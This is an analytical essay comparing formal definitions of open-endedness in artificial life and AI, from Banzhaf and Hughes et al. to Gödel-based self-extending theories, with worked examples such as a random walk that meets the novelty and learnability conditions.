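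Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation alone is not enough, however long it lasts. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, an overview from October 2025, explains why this definition is hard to satisfy. Each innovation opens up a larger space of possibilities, but exploring that space counts only as variation, so the system has to keep enlarging it. Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* draws on Banzhaf's scheme to distinguish exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness. Banzhaf's term "emergence" later became "transformation".

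The program that rewrites its own test could show all three kinds of change. Giving speed a little more weight in the test would be variation. Adding a score for memory use would be innovation. Replacing scores with a debate among several copies of the program over which version to keep would be emergence to an observer who had only the concepts of programs and scores.

Emergence in this sense is close to self-transcendence. The two are nearly the same if the model is the system's model of itself, because an emergent change is then one that its earlier self had no concepts for. Banzhaf and colleagues believe that living things contain such models, coded in their genes and sometimes also in their brains.

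Usually, though, the model belongs to an outside scientist, and then self-transcendence can occur without emergence. A biologist who already has the concept of a many-celled organism would not need a new one when cells first joined together, even if the result was far beyond anything a cell could represent. Emergence can also occur without self-transcendence, because it need not produce something broader. Bacteria that come to live inside a larger organism may lose much of their complexity, even though the partnership adds a new level of organisation. The definition of emergence also does not require the original individual to survive, a condition that the definitions of Goertzel and Weinbaum treat as essential.

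A finite computer also limits how much emergence is possible. If every higher-level thing consists of ten things from the level below, a memory with a billion basic parts can hold 1,000 things six levels up and only one nine levels up. Banzhaf and colleagues conjecture that no finite system made of discrete parts can be open-ended forever unless something outside it expands its limits. They call a system "effectively open-ended" if its highest level still has enough members for further innovation or emergence.

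Programmers often save computing power by building in features that would otherwise have to emerge, such as individuals, reproduction or a measure of fitness. Banzhaf and colleagues call these features shortcuts and believe that every artificial-life simulation so far has used some. A simulation that starts with ready-made organisms cannot show how organisms arise, though it may still produce something new at a higher level. They also suggest that software meant to be open-ended, rather than to simulate an open-ended system, may need to modify its own code as it runs.

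Adams and colleagues' rule-changing procedure is a shortcut of this sort, because the method for changing the rule never changes. *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024) examines an alternative in which constraints that arise inside a system come to act as new rules. López-Díaz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiments, which fix the nodes and possible states in advance and so cannot capture changes in what there is to measure.

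### Adaptation that no program can foresee

A finite system eventually runs out of new states, so Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, considered systems with infinitely many possible states. Their systems are computable, meaning that a program can work out the state at any time from the starting state and the rule. They wanted a definition based on growing complexity, but Kolmogorov complexity was unsuitable because even a program that only counts upwards forever produces numbers of greater and greater Kolmogorov complexity.

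One of the measures they chose instead is sophistication. It divides a description of an object x into a program p, which captures the structure, and data y, which fills in the rest:

$$soph_c(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p(y) = x,\ |p| + |y| \le K(x) + c\,\}$$

The vertical bars mean length in bits. The program must halt on every input, and the program and its data together may be at most c bits longer than the object's shortest description. A million zeros have low sophistication because a short program prints them. A million coin flips also have low sophistication, because the program can simply print its data, which contains all the flips. Only an object with a lot of structure scores highly. The other two measures are coarse sophistication, which is a variant of sophistication, and busy beaver logical depth, which reflects how long it takes to compute an object from a nearly minimal description.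 Both also give random objects low scores.

A system shows strong open-ended evolution if its complexity keeps exceeding its earlier levels and never falls back far. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues apply this to the moments when a system is adapted to its environment. They count a state as adapted if some program of at most ε bits can compute the environment from it. For instance, a short program might calculate where food is from an organism's genes. They consider systems that are adapted infinitely often, at times δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on.

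Their theorem is that if the adapted states of such a system show strong open-ended evolution, no program can calculate δᵢ from i, or even list infinitely many of the adapted times.

The proof assumes that a program can list the adapted times and derives a contradiction. The billionth adapted time then has a short description: the program and the number one billion. The program supplies the structure and stays the same length however far the list goes, while the position in the list is only data. Infinitely many position numbers have no pattern to exploit, so the sophistication of the adapted times at those positions barely grows. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also show that a state is about as complex as the time at which it first appears. The adapted states therefore keep dropping back to low sophistication, which strong open-ended evolution forbids.

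Anyone with the rule and the starting state can run the system to find its state at step one million, or at any other step. But the theorem rules out a general method for predicting when adapted states will appear. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues argue that it is equally impossible to derive in advance how those states will fit the environment, even with complete knowledge of the rules.

It is unclear how many systems the theorem describes. If a computer can simulate both the system and its environment, a program can run that simulation and try every program of ε bits or fewer on each state, gradually increasing the time each one gets. It will eventually find every adapted time, so it will list infinitely many of them. By the theorem's reasoning, the full set of adapted states then cannot show strong open-ended evolution, although some selection from it might.

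Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' example, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is not computable. It evolves programs that run for longer and longer before they halt, and choosing the next one requires solving the halting problem. They defend the example by comparing the biosphere to a huge parallel computer that approximates solutions through survival. We can tell when a species has gone extinct, even though we may be unable to know that it will keep adapting.

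López-Díaz and colleagues took the theorem as a reason to test mechanisms related to undecidability. But their networks have finitely many states, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

### Whether a fixed measure can keep up

Susan Stepney, who worked on the definition by Banzhaf and colleagues, and Simon Hickinbotham think that researchers should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness and not just try to measure it. They argue that any measure depends on a model of the system, and an open-ended system will eventually do something that the model does not cover. For example, a researcher might score a simulated pond by the number of new species of cell that appear each day. If the cells begin to form colonies that reproduce as units, fewer new species of cell may well appear, and the score would then drop just as the most important change takes place.

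The definition of open-endedness can also change in this way. *Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (Stepney, 2021) applies a simple model of open-endedness to itself and arrives at a broader concept.

This is a better argument than Goertzel's general claim that open-ended intelligence eludes formalisation, because it explains how a particular measure would fail. It does not show that measurement is useless, though. Counting cell species worked until the colonies appeared, and the researcher can then count kinds of colony instead. But somebody has to notice that a switch is needed, and scores from before and after it are not comparable.

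Adams and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their definition requires only a comparison with what fixed rules could have produced, so nobody has to recognise what is new. But the comparison needs a complete list of the possible states and rules, and a system that changes its own concepts would outgrow that list. López-Díaz and colleagues accept much of the objection and present their score as a check on one chosen description of a system over a limited time.

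Hughes and colleagues reject the objection and think that quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important. Like Olivier Sigaud and colleagues, they judge a system by what an observer can learn from its output, so they do not need a list of everything it might do.

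## Open-endedness as novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness only by how well an observer can predict what a system produces, regardless of how the system works inside. In one of their examples, the system is a research lab, the artifacts it produces are papers, and the observer is a research student at another lab. The papers are novel to the student if every paper is eventually followed by a more surprising one. They are learnable if reading earlier papers helps the student predict later ones.

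### The two conditions

After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model that can predict the T-th artifact, for any T > t. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is. Because the system may involve chance, the definition uses the expected loss, E, which is the average loss over the possible outcomes.

Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

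In words, if the observer stops learning at any time t, then every later artifact T is eventually followed by an artifact T′ that this observer would predict even worse than T. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still.

Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

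In words, for any artifact T and any two times before it, an observer who watches until the later time predicts T better than one who stops at the earlier time. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both conditions.

Observers express their interests through the loss, so the definition has no separate condition for being interesting. The student's loss, for example, depends on a paper's method and ignores its font. Observers must fix the loss before they know anything about the system. Otherwise the student could call any lab open-ended by ignoring its papers and judging the student's own ideas instead.

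### Noise, memory and the choice of observer

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. Suppose the observer predicts the brightness of one dot, which varies around an unknown average with a variance of 1, by averaging the t frames seen so far. The expected squared error is 1 + 1/t, which is 1.1 after ten frames and 1.01 after a hundred. It keeps falling, so the noise is learnable. But the error is the same for the next frame as for the millionth, so the noise is not novel. (They say that the novelty disappears once the observer has learned the statistics. By their inequality it was never there.)

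Now suppose someone regularly switches the TV to a channel with an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but studying the old channels does not help them predict the next one, so learnability fails.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, which would not find them new. For a given observer, the question has a definite answer, which researchers could look for by testing how well people predict the system. It is not known whether all reasonable observers would agree, but they might if their predictions all approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simpler explanations.

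Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. A person who reads Wikipedia in a suitable order may find it open-ended for a while, but eventually they start to forget. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, so a longer history stops helping. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them over any horizon. No system can literally meet the finite definition, because it requires a more surprising artifact to follow each one and nothing follows the last artifact within the horizon, but the intention is clear enough.

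An appendix restates the definition in terms of compression. The observer encodes each artifact in bits, using what it has learned from the history so far. Novelty then means that, from any fixed time, some later artifact always needs a longer code. Learnability means that a given artifact's code gets shorter as the history grows. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this code length depends on the observer. The team conjectures that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions but does not prove it.

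### Requiring only newness

A year earlier, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, had proposed a much weaker condition. A process is open-ended for an observer if, at every point in time, it will later produce something that the observer will consider new. Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things. They kept the condition weak because earlier definitions had combined open-endedness with other properties, such as autonomy and intrinsic motivation, which made it hard to tell what was specific to open-endedness.

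A drawback is that trivial processes also count as open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goals are to count to ever higher numbers. Another agent might aim for higher and higher speeds that approach its maximum without reaching it. They suggest relying on more demanding observers, or requiring the process to keep producing new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

The counting agent does not meet the definition by Hughes and colleagues. Once an observer has worked out the pattern, every prediction is exactly right, so the loss is zero and can neither rise nor fall.

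Neither definition is easy to check. Sigaud and colleagues point out that one would have to wait forever to confirm that new goals keep appearing. They propose plotting the number of new goals over an agent's life and extrapolating. Even a logarithmic curve, on which each new goal takes longer to appear than the last, would count as open-ended.

### Which AI systems qualified in 2024

Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended but narrow. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it produces during training. They are novel to experts because they win with moves that professionals would rarely play, and learnable because people who study them do better against the program. An oracle that already knew the optimal strategy and judged AlphaGo by its win rate against that strategy would find nothing novel. The existence of an optimal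 strategy also suggests that the novelty must eventually run out for human experts if training gets close enough to it.

The agent AdA learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. The training process favours tasks from which AdA can learn the most, so its skills build up in an order that people can follow. After about a month of training, the novelty starts to level off because the tasks are not varied enough and AdA's neural network is too small. Hughes and colleagues therefore give AdA a time horizon of about one month, and think ten times as much computing power would almost certainly take it past the point where it stops being open-ended.

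POET evolves a population of agents, each paired with a terrain that also evolves. Random mutations make the terrains unpredictable, but each mutation is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to what it is like. POET's novelty should also level off once the agents can solve every terrain the program can generate.

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, were not open-ended in this sense. The models learned from a fixed set of data, so an observer who could model that data would eventually have nothing left to learn from them. They suggested that developers could get around this by continually retraining a model on new data, or by using its context (the text it is currently working from) to recombine ideas and checking the results against some external measure.

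The verdict is now mostly of historical interest because it concerned models that only reproduce patterns in a fixed dataset, and many later systems test what they produce. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) reports a talk in which Edward Hughes proposed using language models to vary ideas and select the interesting ones. One of its examples is AlphaEvolve, which found a more efficient way to multiply matrices than any known since 1969. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude agents an unsolved problem about whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents came close to solving it in about 800 cumulative hours, while two researchers had made modest progress in about a week. However, people chose the problem, and a single project cannot show that the agents would keep making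 discoveries.

Several later papers still see a gap between current AI and open-endedness. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) asks whether a pretrained language model can be adapted to set its own tasks, and how far current agents are from being open-ended. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. Hegelich and colleagues consider AI still bounded by the framework in which it represents the world. These objections concern how the agents work, which the definition by Hughes and colleagues does not consider, so an agent that explored purely by chance might still qualify as open-ended. *TerraLingua* (2026) makes a more relevant objection, that current language-model agents lack mechanisms for accumulating knowledge. If their artifacts do not build on one another, the earlier ones may not help an observer predict the later ones.

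Other papers have used the definition. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, explains in an appendix how the method satisfies the two conditions. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt both inequalities and say that fully open-ended AI is not yet widely deployed, but that recent agents show precursors of it.

### A random walk qualifies

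The two conditions also let in processes that create nothing. The calculation below is not in the paper by Hughes and colleagues.

A walker starts at 0 and tosses a fair coin every second to decide whether to step one place left or one place right. The artifacts are the walker's positions, and the observer knows the rule. Future steps are as likely to go left as right, so the best prediction of position X_T, judged by squared error, is the latest position, X_t. The error is the sum of the T − t steps in between. Each step contributes 1 to the expected square of that sum, and the cross terms cancel because the tosses are independent. Therefore

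$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = \mathbb{E}[(X_T - X_t)^2] = T - t$$

The walk is novel because, for a fixed t, the expected loss rises by 1 when the target moves from T to T′ = T + 1. It is learnable because, for a fixed T, the expected loss falls from T − t to T − t′ when the observer watches until a later time t′. For example, an observer who has seen 10 steps has an expected loss of 20 for position 30 and 30 for position 40. After 20 steps, the expected loss for position 30 is 10. Both conditions hold at all times, so the walk is infinitely open-ended, even though the observer knew everything about how it works from the start.

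Hughes and colleagues say that taking the expectation removes the effect of pure chance. Chance is harmless with the television, where it adds the same amount to every expected loss, but in the random walk it accumulates, so the expected loss grows with each step further ahead. The compression version has the same problem, since an ideal code needs an average of 1 bit for the walker's position one step ahead, 1.5 bits for two steps, and about 1.8 bits for three.

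A process can satisfy the definition by Hughes and colleagues even if it keeps returning to the same states. Suppose a lamp has a 10% chance of switching between on and off each minute. The observer states a probability that it will be on at some later time, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and what happens (1 for on, 0 for off). The expected loss is 0.09 one minute ahead, about 0.148 two minutes ahead and about 0.184 three minutes ahead, and it keeps rising towards 0.25. So the lamp is both novel and learnable forever. Sigaud and colleagues would exclude it because it only ever produces two things, but their definition admits the counting agent, which the definition by Hughes and colleagues excludes. Neither definition is therefore simply a stricter version of the other.

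The argument that POET is open-ended is much like the argument for the walk. Chance makes distant terrains hard to predict, while small steps make recent terrains a good guide to the next. Learning to cross difficult terrain is a real achievement of POET's agents, but novelty and learnability do not distinguish POET from a walk driven by coin tosses.

### Repairing the conditions

Hughes and colleagues come closest to replying in another appendix, where they suggest subtracting an estimate of the uncertainty due to chance. All of the walk's expected loss is due to chance, so the subtraction leaves nothing and both conditions fail. The same happens with the lamp. However, the subtraction would also remove some of the novelty of systems that explore by chance, including POET and biological evolution.

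The subtraction also does not rule out every walk. Suppose the steps have an unknown average and vary around it with a variance of 1. The observer estimates the average from the t steps so far, and any error in the estimate is multiplied by the T − t steps still to come. This adds (T − t)²/t to the expected loss. The subtraction does not remove this term, because it comes from the observer's ignorance of the average and not from chance. After 10 steps, the remaining loss is 10 for position 20 and 40 for position 30. After 20 steps, the loss for position 30 falls to 5. Both conditions hold again, although the observer learns only a single number, more and more precisely.

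An observer could rule out the original walk by predicting its steps instead of its positions, because the steps are noise, like the television's. But the observer has to choose the loss without knowing the system, so they cannot base that choice on having recognised a random walk.

Learnability can also be too strict, because a single uninformative artifact violates it. If the lab reprints an old paper by mistake, the student predicts the next paper no better after reading the reprint than before. The condition requires the expected loss to fall between any two times, so the lab no longer counts as open-ended, however good its other papers are.

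Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strict, and offer a version that they describe as weaker and more practical:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta$$

The chance that a longer history fails to reduce the actual loss must be less than some small number δ. The reprint still fails this condition, because its loss is certain not to fall. The new version excludes the original walk if δ is one half or less. When the target is two steps away, predicting now gives a squared error of either 0 or 4, with equal chances, and waiting one step gives an error of exactly 1, so waiting is better on average but worse half the time. The same is probably true of many worthwhile systems in which chance plays a large part, and the condition would exclude them too. A simpler repair would be to require the loss to fall eventually instead of at every step, but that would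 accept the original walk as well as the reprint.

### Must a superintelligence be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that an artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define such an intelligence as one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They reason that since human individuals and societies accumulate new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, a system that surpasses us must be capable of it too. Tim Rocktäschel, one of the team, made the same connection in the abstract of a later talk, *Open-Endedness and World Models* (2025).

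The conclusion follows only if the "wide range of tasks" includes invention, in which case it is almost part of the definition. Otherwise, a system could outperform everyone at law, surgery and engineering as people practise them today without adding anything to those fields. Hughes and colleagues themselves point out that a process for automatically building general AI could stop producing anything new once it had met its target, such as passing a Turing test.

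The premise about humans also holds better for societies than for individuals. Humanity has been inventing things for thousands of years, but each inventor has only a few decades and a limited memory. A machine could outdo every individual inventor and still run out of ideas after a few centuries, so the argument supports open-endedness over a finite horizon at most.

The most serious difficulty is that a system is open-ended only relative to an observer. Hughes and colleagues concede that if people could no longer understand a system's work, it would stop being open-ended for them, since they could no longer learn from it. A machine could therefore stop being open-ended for people by becoming too intelligent, which is a problem for the claim that every superintelligence is open-ended. They allow that it might still be open-ended with itself as the observer, but their conclusion calls for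 systems that *people* find novel and learnable. That is a sensible aim, partly because people can hardly oversee what they cannot understand, but superhuman ability does not guarantee it.

They argue separately that such a system will need to form hypotheses and test them against evidence, because high-quality training data may soon run out and existing data rarely records how ideas developed. They accept that the right dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. This seems to me the better argument, but it supports experimentation more than it supports the two inequalities, which a random walk satisfies without any testing.

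### Usefulness, ability and self-change

An artifact can be novel and learnable without being useful. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares AI agents with human entrants in machine-learning competitions. It examines 92 agent attempts that ranked in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for impact. When such ideas were refined, the median change in impact was zero. The paper measures novelty against what people had already tried, rather than by an observer's loss.

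Nor does the system have to become more capable. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection directly, and propose a definition based on reward. They consider bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action A and receives a reward that depends on some unknown facts about the environment, θ. Their "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an action must contain to earn ρ on average:

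$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

An environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent can keep growing in proportion to time. A choice among eight slot machines is not open-ended, because naming the best machine never takes more than 3 bits. An endless supply of unrelated machines does not qualify either, because the useful information grows only logarithmically.

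Their example of an environment that does qualify amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed, unknown amount to the reward when it is on. These amounts average −1, and only about one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that sticks to the first 100 switches can never use more than 100 bits of information. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess consistent with the evidence so far, fails because it calls for turning on infinitely many switches at once. It succeeds when the agent applies it to a gradually growing set of switches.

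This standard would probably exclude the walk with the unknown average, because information about a single number also grows only logarithmically. But so far it applies only to bandit problems, and someone has to supply the reward, which brings back the fixed goal that Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to avoid. The standard also doesn't require large improvements. Zhu and Van Roy show that a version of the switches with rewards of only 0 or 1 still qualifies, so an agent may need increasing amounts of information for ever smaller gains.

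Other proposals change what counts as interesting. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) measures progress inside the system, by whether it learns fewer, more reusable parts that it can combine in more varied and deeper ways. In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Kenneth Stanley, who leads an open-endedness research team, asks for a search that keeps making interesting discoveries, ideally ones that become more interesting over time. A random walk would presumably fail both tests, though Stanley's wording leaves readers to decide what counts as "interesting".

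The definition does not require the system to change itself. The coin-tosser follows the same rule forever, and only the observer learns. To apply the definition to self-improvement, one has to treat versions of the system as the artifacts, as Hughes and colleagues do with AlphaGo's strategies. Even then, the two conditions can hold without any improvement. If a program repeatedly changed one of its own settings by a small random amount, its versions would be harder to predict the further ahead the observer looked and easier to predict the longer the observer had watched. Version 50 might well be worse than version 1 at everything.

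## Systems that extend their own language

A random walk satisfies the two conditions of Hughes and colleagues because those conditions don't depend on how a system works. Hegelich and colleagues define open-ended intelligence by what happens inside the system. They argue that a system can learn only what its language can express, so it must keep enlarging that language to keep developing. "Language" here means all the concepts and rules a system uses to represent the world, including its own purposes.

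Their definition describes an architecture that deals with ambiguity by keeping alternative interpretations in memory and "recursively transforming both its representational framework and its own teleology" (its purposes). Each transformation "increases the system's expressive capacity while simultaneously introducing new ambiguity", which the next transformation can work on, so the process never has to end.

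### Why a fixed purpose runs out

For a program meant to recognise birdsong, recordings of birds count as data and traffic noise does not. Hegelich and colleagues assume that more data never lowers the program's best possible performance, and that this performance has an upper limit. The best possible performance therefore levels off as data increases, however much computing power the program has.

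The program could adopt new purposes, but these also run out if they are all defined using the same fixed set of distinctions. Three yes-or-no distinctions, such as loud or quiet, high or low, and near or far, separate signals into eight kinds. If each new purpose must admit some kind of signal that no earlier purpose admitted, the series ends after at most eight purposes. Adding a fourth distinction would let the series continue, which is why Hegelich and colleagues want a language that can grow. Even a growing language cannot continue the series forever in a machine whose sensors can deliver only finitely many different signals, because its purposes will eventually have admitted them all.

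*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar limit the "stopping problem", by analogy with the halting problem. Its agent consists of a cognitive architecture (C), skills (U) and values (V), which develop together, and the problem is where this development stops. In one example, monkeys are physically able to make fire by rubbing sticks together but do not recognise that fire would be worth having, so they stop exploring once they have mastered feeding and reproduction. An agent can also stop because a skill is beyond it, as flying is for a monkey, or because its architecture cannot find anything further to pursue.

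Hegelich and colleagues blame the problem on fixed values, reading V as a list settled in advance from which the agent only selects. This reading is not quite fair to He and colleagues, whose agents acquire new values as they develop, moving from their own comfort to their relations with others and then to society. He and colleagues also do not prove that every agent stops. In their simplest equations, an agent may settle down, cycle or grow without limit, depending on the coefficients. The monkeys still illustrate the point well, because they are held back by something they cannot represent as valuable.

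### From one level to the next

In the formal model, the system has a language, a set of axioms and a set of proof rules at each level n:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = (L_n, \Gamma_n, \vdash_n)$$

If the axioms are consistent, a program can list them, and they are strong enough for a certain amount of arithmetic, then there are statements they can neither prove nor refute. This is Gödel's first theorem, in a version strengthened by the logician J. Barkley Rosser. The system accepts a statement only if its axioms prove it and rejects one only if they refute it, so it leaves these statements unresolved.

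Hegelich and colleagues divide the unresolved statements into two sets. I^loc contains those that the axioms can prove or refute but the system has not yet resolved, and I^inc contains those that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Further reasoning shrinks I^loc but has no effect on I^inc, and by Gödel's theorem I^inc is never empty.

To settle a statement in I^inc, the system needs a successor with different axioms. The successor must meet the same three requirements as its predecessor. It must also come with a translation, τ, of the old language into the new one, so that it can describe its predecessor's statements and proofs. It does not have to agree with them or keep their old meanings. Hegelich and colleagues call a successor decisive if it settles at least one statement that its predecessor could not:

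$$\exists x \in I^{\mathrm{inc}}:\quad \mathcal{F}_{n+1} \vdash \tau(x)\ \text{ or }\ \mathcal{F}_{n+1} \vdash \neg\tau(x)$$

They assume that a decisive successor exists whenever the system needs one, and that the system chooses a decisive one. The successor still has undecidable statements of its own.

A built-in trigger starts an extension when the system's distance from a resting state drops below a threshold. Hegelich and colleagues assume that each round of reasoning shrinks this distance by at least a fixed factor, an assumption much like Mikeda and Goertzel's contraction condition. If the distance starts at 1 and halves each round, a threshold of 0.01 sets off the trigger after seven rounds, when the distance is 1/128.

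### Two successors of a small theory

Robinson arithmetic is about the smallest theory that meets the requirements. Three of its seven axioms concern counting: adding one never gives zero, adding one to different numbers gives different results, and every number except zero is one more than some number. The other four define addition and multiplication.

These axioms prove that 0 ≠ 1, that 1 ≠ 2, and so on for each particular number, but they neither prove nor refute the general statement "no number equals itself plus one". The statement is true for the ordinary whole numbers, where the axioms hold, so the axioms cannot refute it. They cannot prove it either, because all seven also hold in a system where it is false. This system adds a single object, ∞, to the whole numbers. Any sum or product that includes ∞ equals ∞, except that ∞ × 0 = 0. The general statement is false in this system because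 ∞ + 1 = ∞.

The system now has two possible successors, one that adopts the statement as an axiom and one that adopts its negation and can add the name ∞ to its language. Both are consistent and decisive. The successor with ∞ also has a new ambiguity, because the axioms determine ∞ × 0 but not 0 × ∞, which could be ∞ or 0.

The original theory gives no reason to prefer one successor over the other. Ruling out ∞ is better for counting sheep, but the arithmetic built into most computers includes a value called infinity, which stays the same when one adds 1 to it.

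Hegelich and colleagues want the system to learn from a failed proof attempt, rather than simply adopt or reject the statement it could not prove. In this example, the attempt would show that zero differs from zero plus one, and that if a number differs from the next number, then the next number also differs from the one after it. It would lack only the premise that a property belongs to every number if it holds for zero and always passes from one number to the next. The attempt thus reduces the original statement to this premise for one particular property, that of differing from the next number.

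Hegelich and colleagues prove that any such reduction of an undecidable statement contains at least one undecidable premise. If the axioms could settle every premise, they could also settle the original statement. The system can then build one successor that adopts the undecidable premise and another that rejects it.

In this example the premise is equivalent to the original statement, so adopting it adds nothing. A mathematician might notice that the same premise would be useful for other properties and adopt it for all of them at once. That would turn Robinson arithmetic into Peano arithmetic, which is far stronger and sufficient for most ordinary number theory. The construction by Hegelich and colleagues does not include this generalising step, which seems to require most of the intelligence.

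### What the system cannot know in advance

The argument with ∞ showed that one statement was undecidable, but no program can sort all unresolved statements into those the axioms can settle and those they cannot. Such a program would let us solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Take any program P and the statement "P halts", which arithmetic can express. If P halts, Robinson arithmetic can prove it by tracing each step of the run. So if the sorting program classified the statement as undecidable, we would know that P never halts. If it classified the statement as decidable, a search through all possible proofs would eventually find a proof that P halts or a proof that it doesn't.

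The system therefore has to experiment on premises whose status it does not know. Hegelich and colleagues work out what happens in each case:

| Actual status of the premise | Successor that adopts it | Successor that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Provable | Consistent, but settles nothing new | Inconsistent |
| Refutable | Inconsistent | Consistent, but settles nothing new |
| Undecidable | Consistent and decisive | Consistent and decisive |

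The system also cannot prove that a successor is consistent if the successor keeps all the old axioms. Such a proof would show that the old axioms are consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving that from the old axioms themselves. The Gödel machine avoids such risks by changing itself only after it proves that the change is an improvement, but it has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

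Hegelich and colleagues propose developing several successors in parallel and discarding those that run into contradictions. But a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to appear, and some bad successors never produce one. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so one can add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. The resulting theory is a decisive successor. It also proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find one, so a system that relied on the theory could wait forever for the program to finish.

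### Turing and Feferman's ever stronger theories

Logicians have studied a more principled way to choose new axioms since the 1930s. Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, noted that Gödel's theorem shows how to make an incomplete system more complete, and considered repeating the step for ever. In the simplest version, each theory adds an axiom stating that the theory before it is consistent:

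$$T_0 = T, \qquad T_{n+1} = T_n + \mathrm{Con}(T_n)$$

*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains that, by Gödel's second theorem, each theory is strictly stronger than the last, provided that the starting theory is sound enough. There is also a reason for the choice of axiom, since someone who trusts T already has grounds to accept that T is consistent and no such grounds to accept that it is inconsistent. In *Reflecting on incompleteness*, the logician Solomon Feferman describes these larger systems as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

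The sequence can continue beyond the finite stages. Combining all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on gives T_ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, a number that comes after all the whole numbers. Adding the axiom that T_ω is consistent gives T_{ω+1}. Stating that axiom requires a program that lists the theories making up T_ω, and different programs can lead to different results.

Turing proved that if a statement says that all whole numbers pass some mechanical check, and the statement is true, then there is a way of listing the theories so that T_{ω+1} proves it. One example, if it is true, is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes".

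In the proof, the program that lists the theories also checks the even numbers as it goes. If it ever found a counterexample, it would add T_{ω+1} to the list of theories that make up T_ω. T_ω would then include an axiom stating its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make it inconsistent. So if T_ω is consistent, there is no counterexample, and T_{ω+1} has the consistency of T_ω as an axiom. But we can be sure that the program lists the intended theories only if we already know that there is no counterexample. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) quotes Turing's verdict that "[t]his completeness theorem as usual is of no value."

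Turing also conjectured that a similar sequence could reach every true statement of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger report in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that Feferman refuted this in 1962 for the kind of axiom Turing had in mind, but proved it for a stronger kind. For each formula φ, the stronger axiom states that if the current theory proves φ of a particular number, then φ is true of that number.

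Pakhomov and colleagues nonetheless call Feferman's theorem a negative result. Every true statement has a proof within a fixed (infinite) number of extensions, so the number of extensions needed cannot properly measure how deep a statement is. It does work as a measure for theories if one allows only natural ways of listing the stages. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) notes that Turing had already suggested this restriction. No single listing can produce every true statement, because that would give a consistent theory with listable axioms that proves them all, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

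Turing's simplest sequence is also a good test of the definition by Hegelich and colleagues. If T proves only truths, every theory in the sequence is consistent and settles a statement that its predecessor could not. The translation is trivial because the language never changes. A short program can generate the sequence for ever without inventing a concept, so a system can keep meeting the requirements for a decisive successor without extending its language.

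Hegelich and colleagues rule out such sequences by separately assuming that each successor contains information no short program could compute from the earlier levels. They also prove that no fixed architecture can keep meeting this assumption without outside input. The assumption contributes more to open-endedness than incompleteness does. They acknowledge that incompleteness guarantees only that the sequence can continue, not that its members differ "in any way a reader would call progress". They also acknowledge that the guarantee covers only systems that meet the formal requirements, which a neural network with contradictory beliefs does not.

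### When learning levels off

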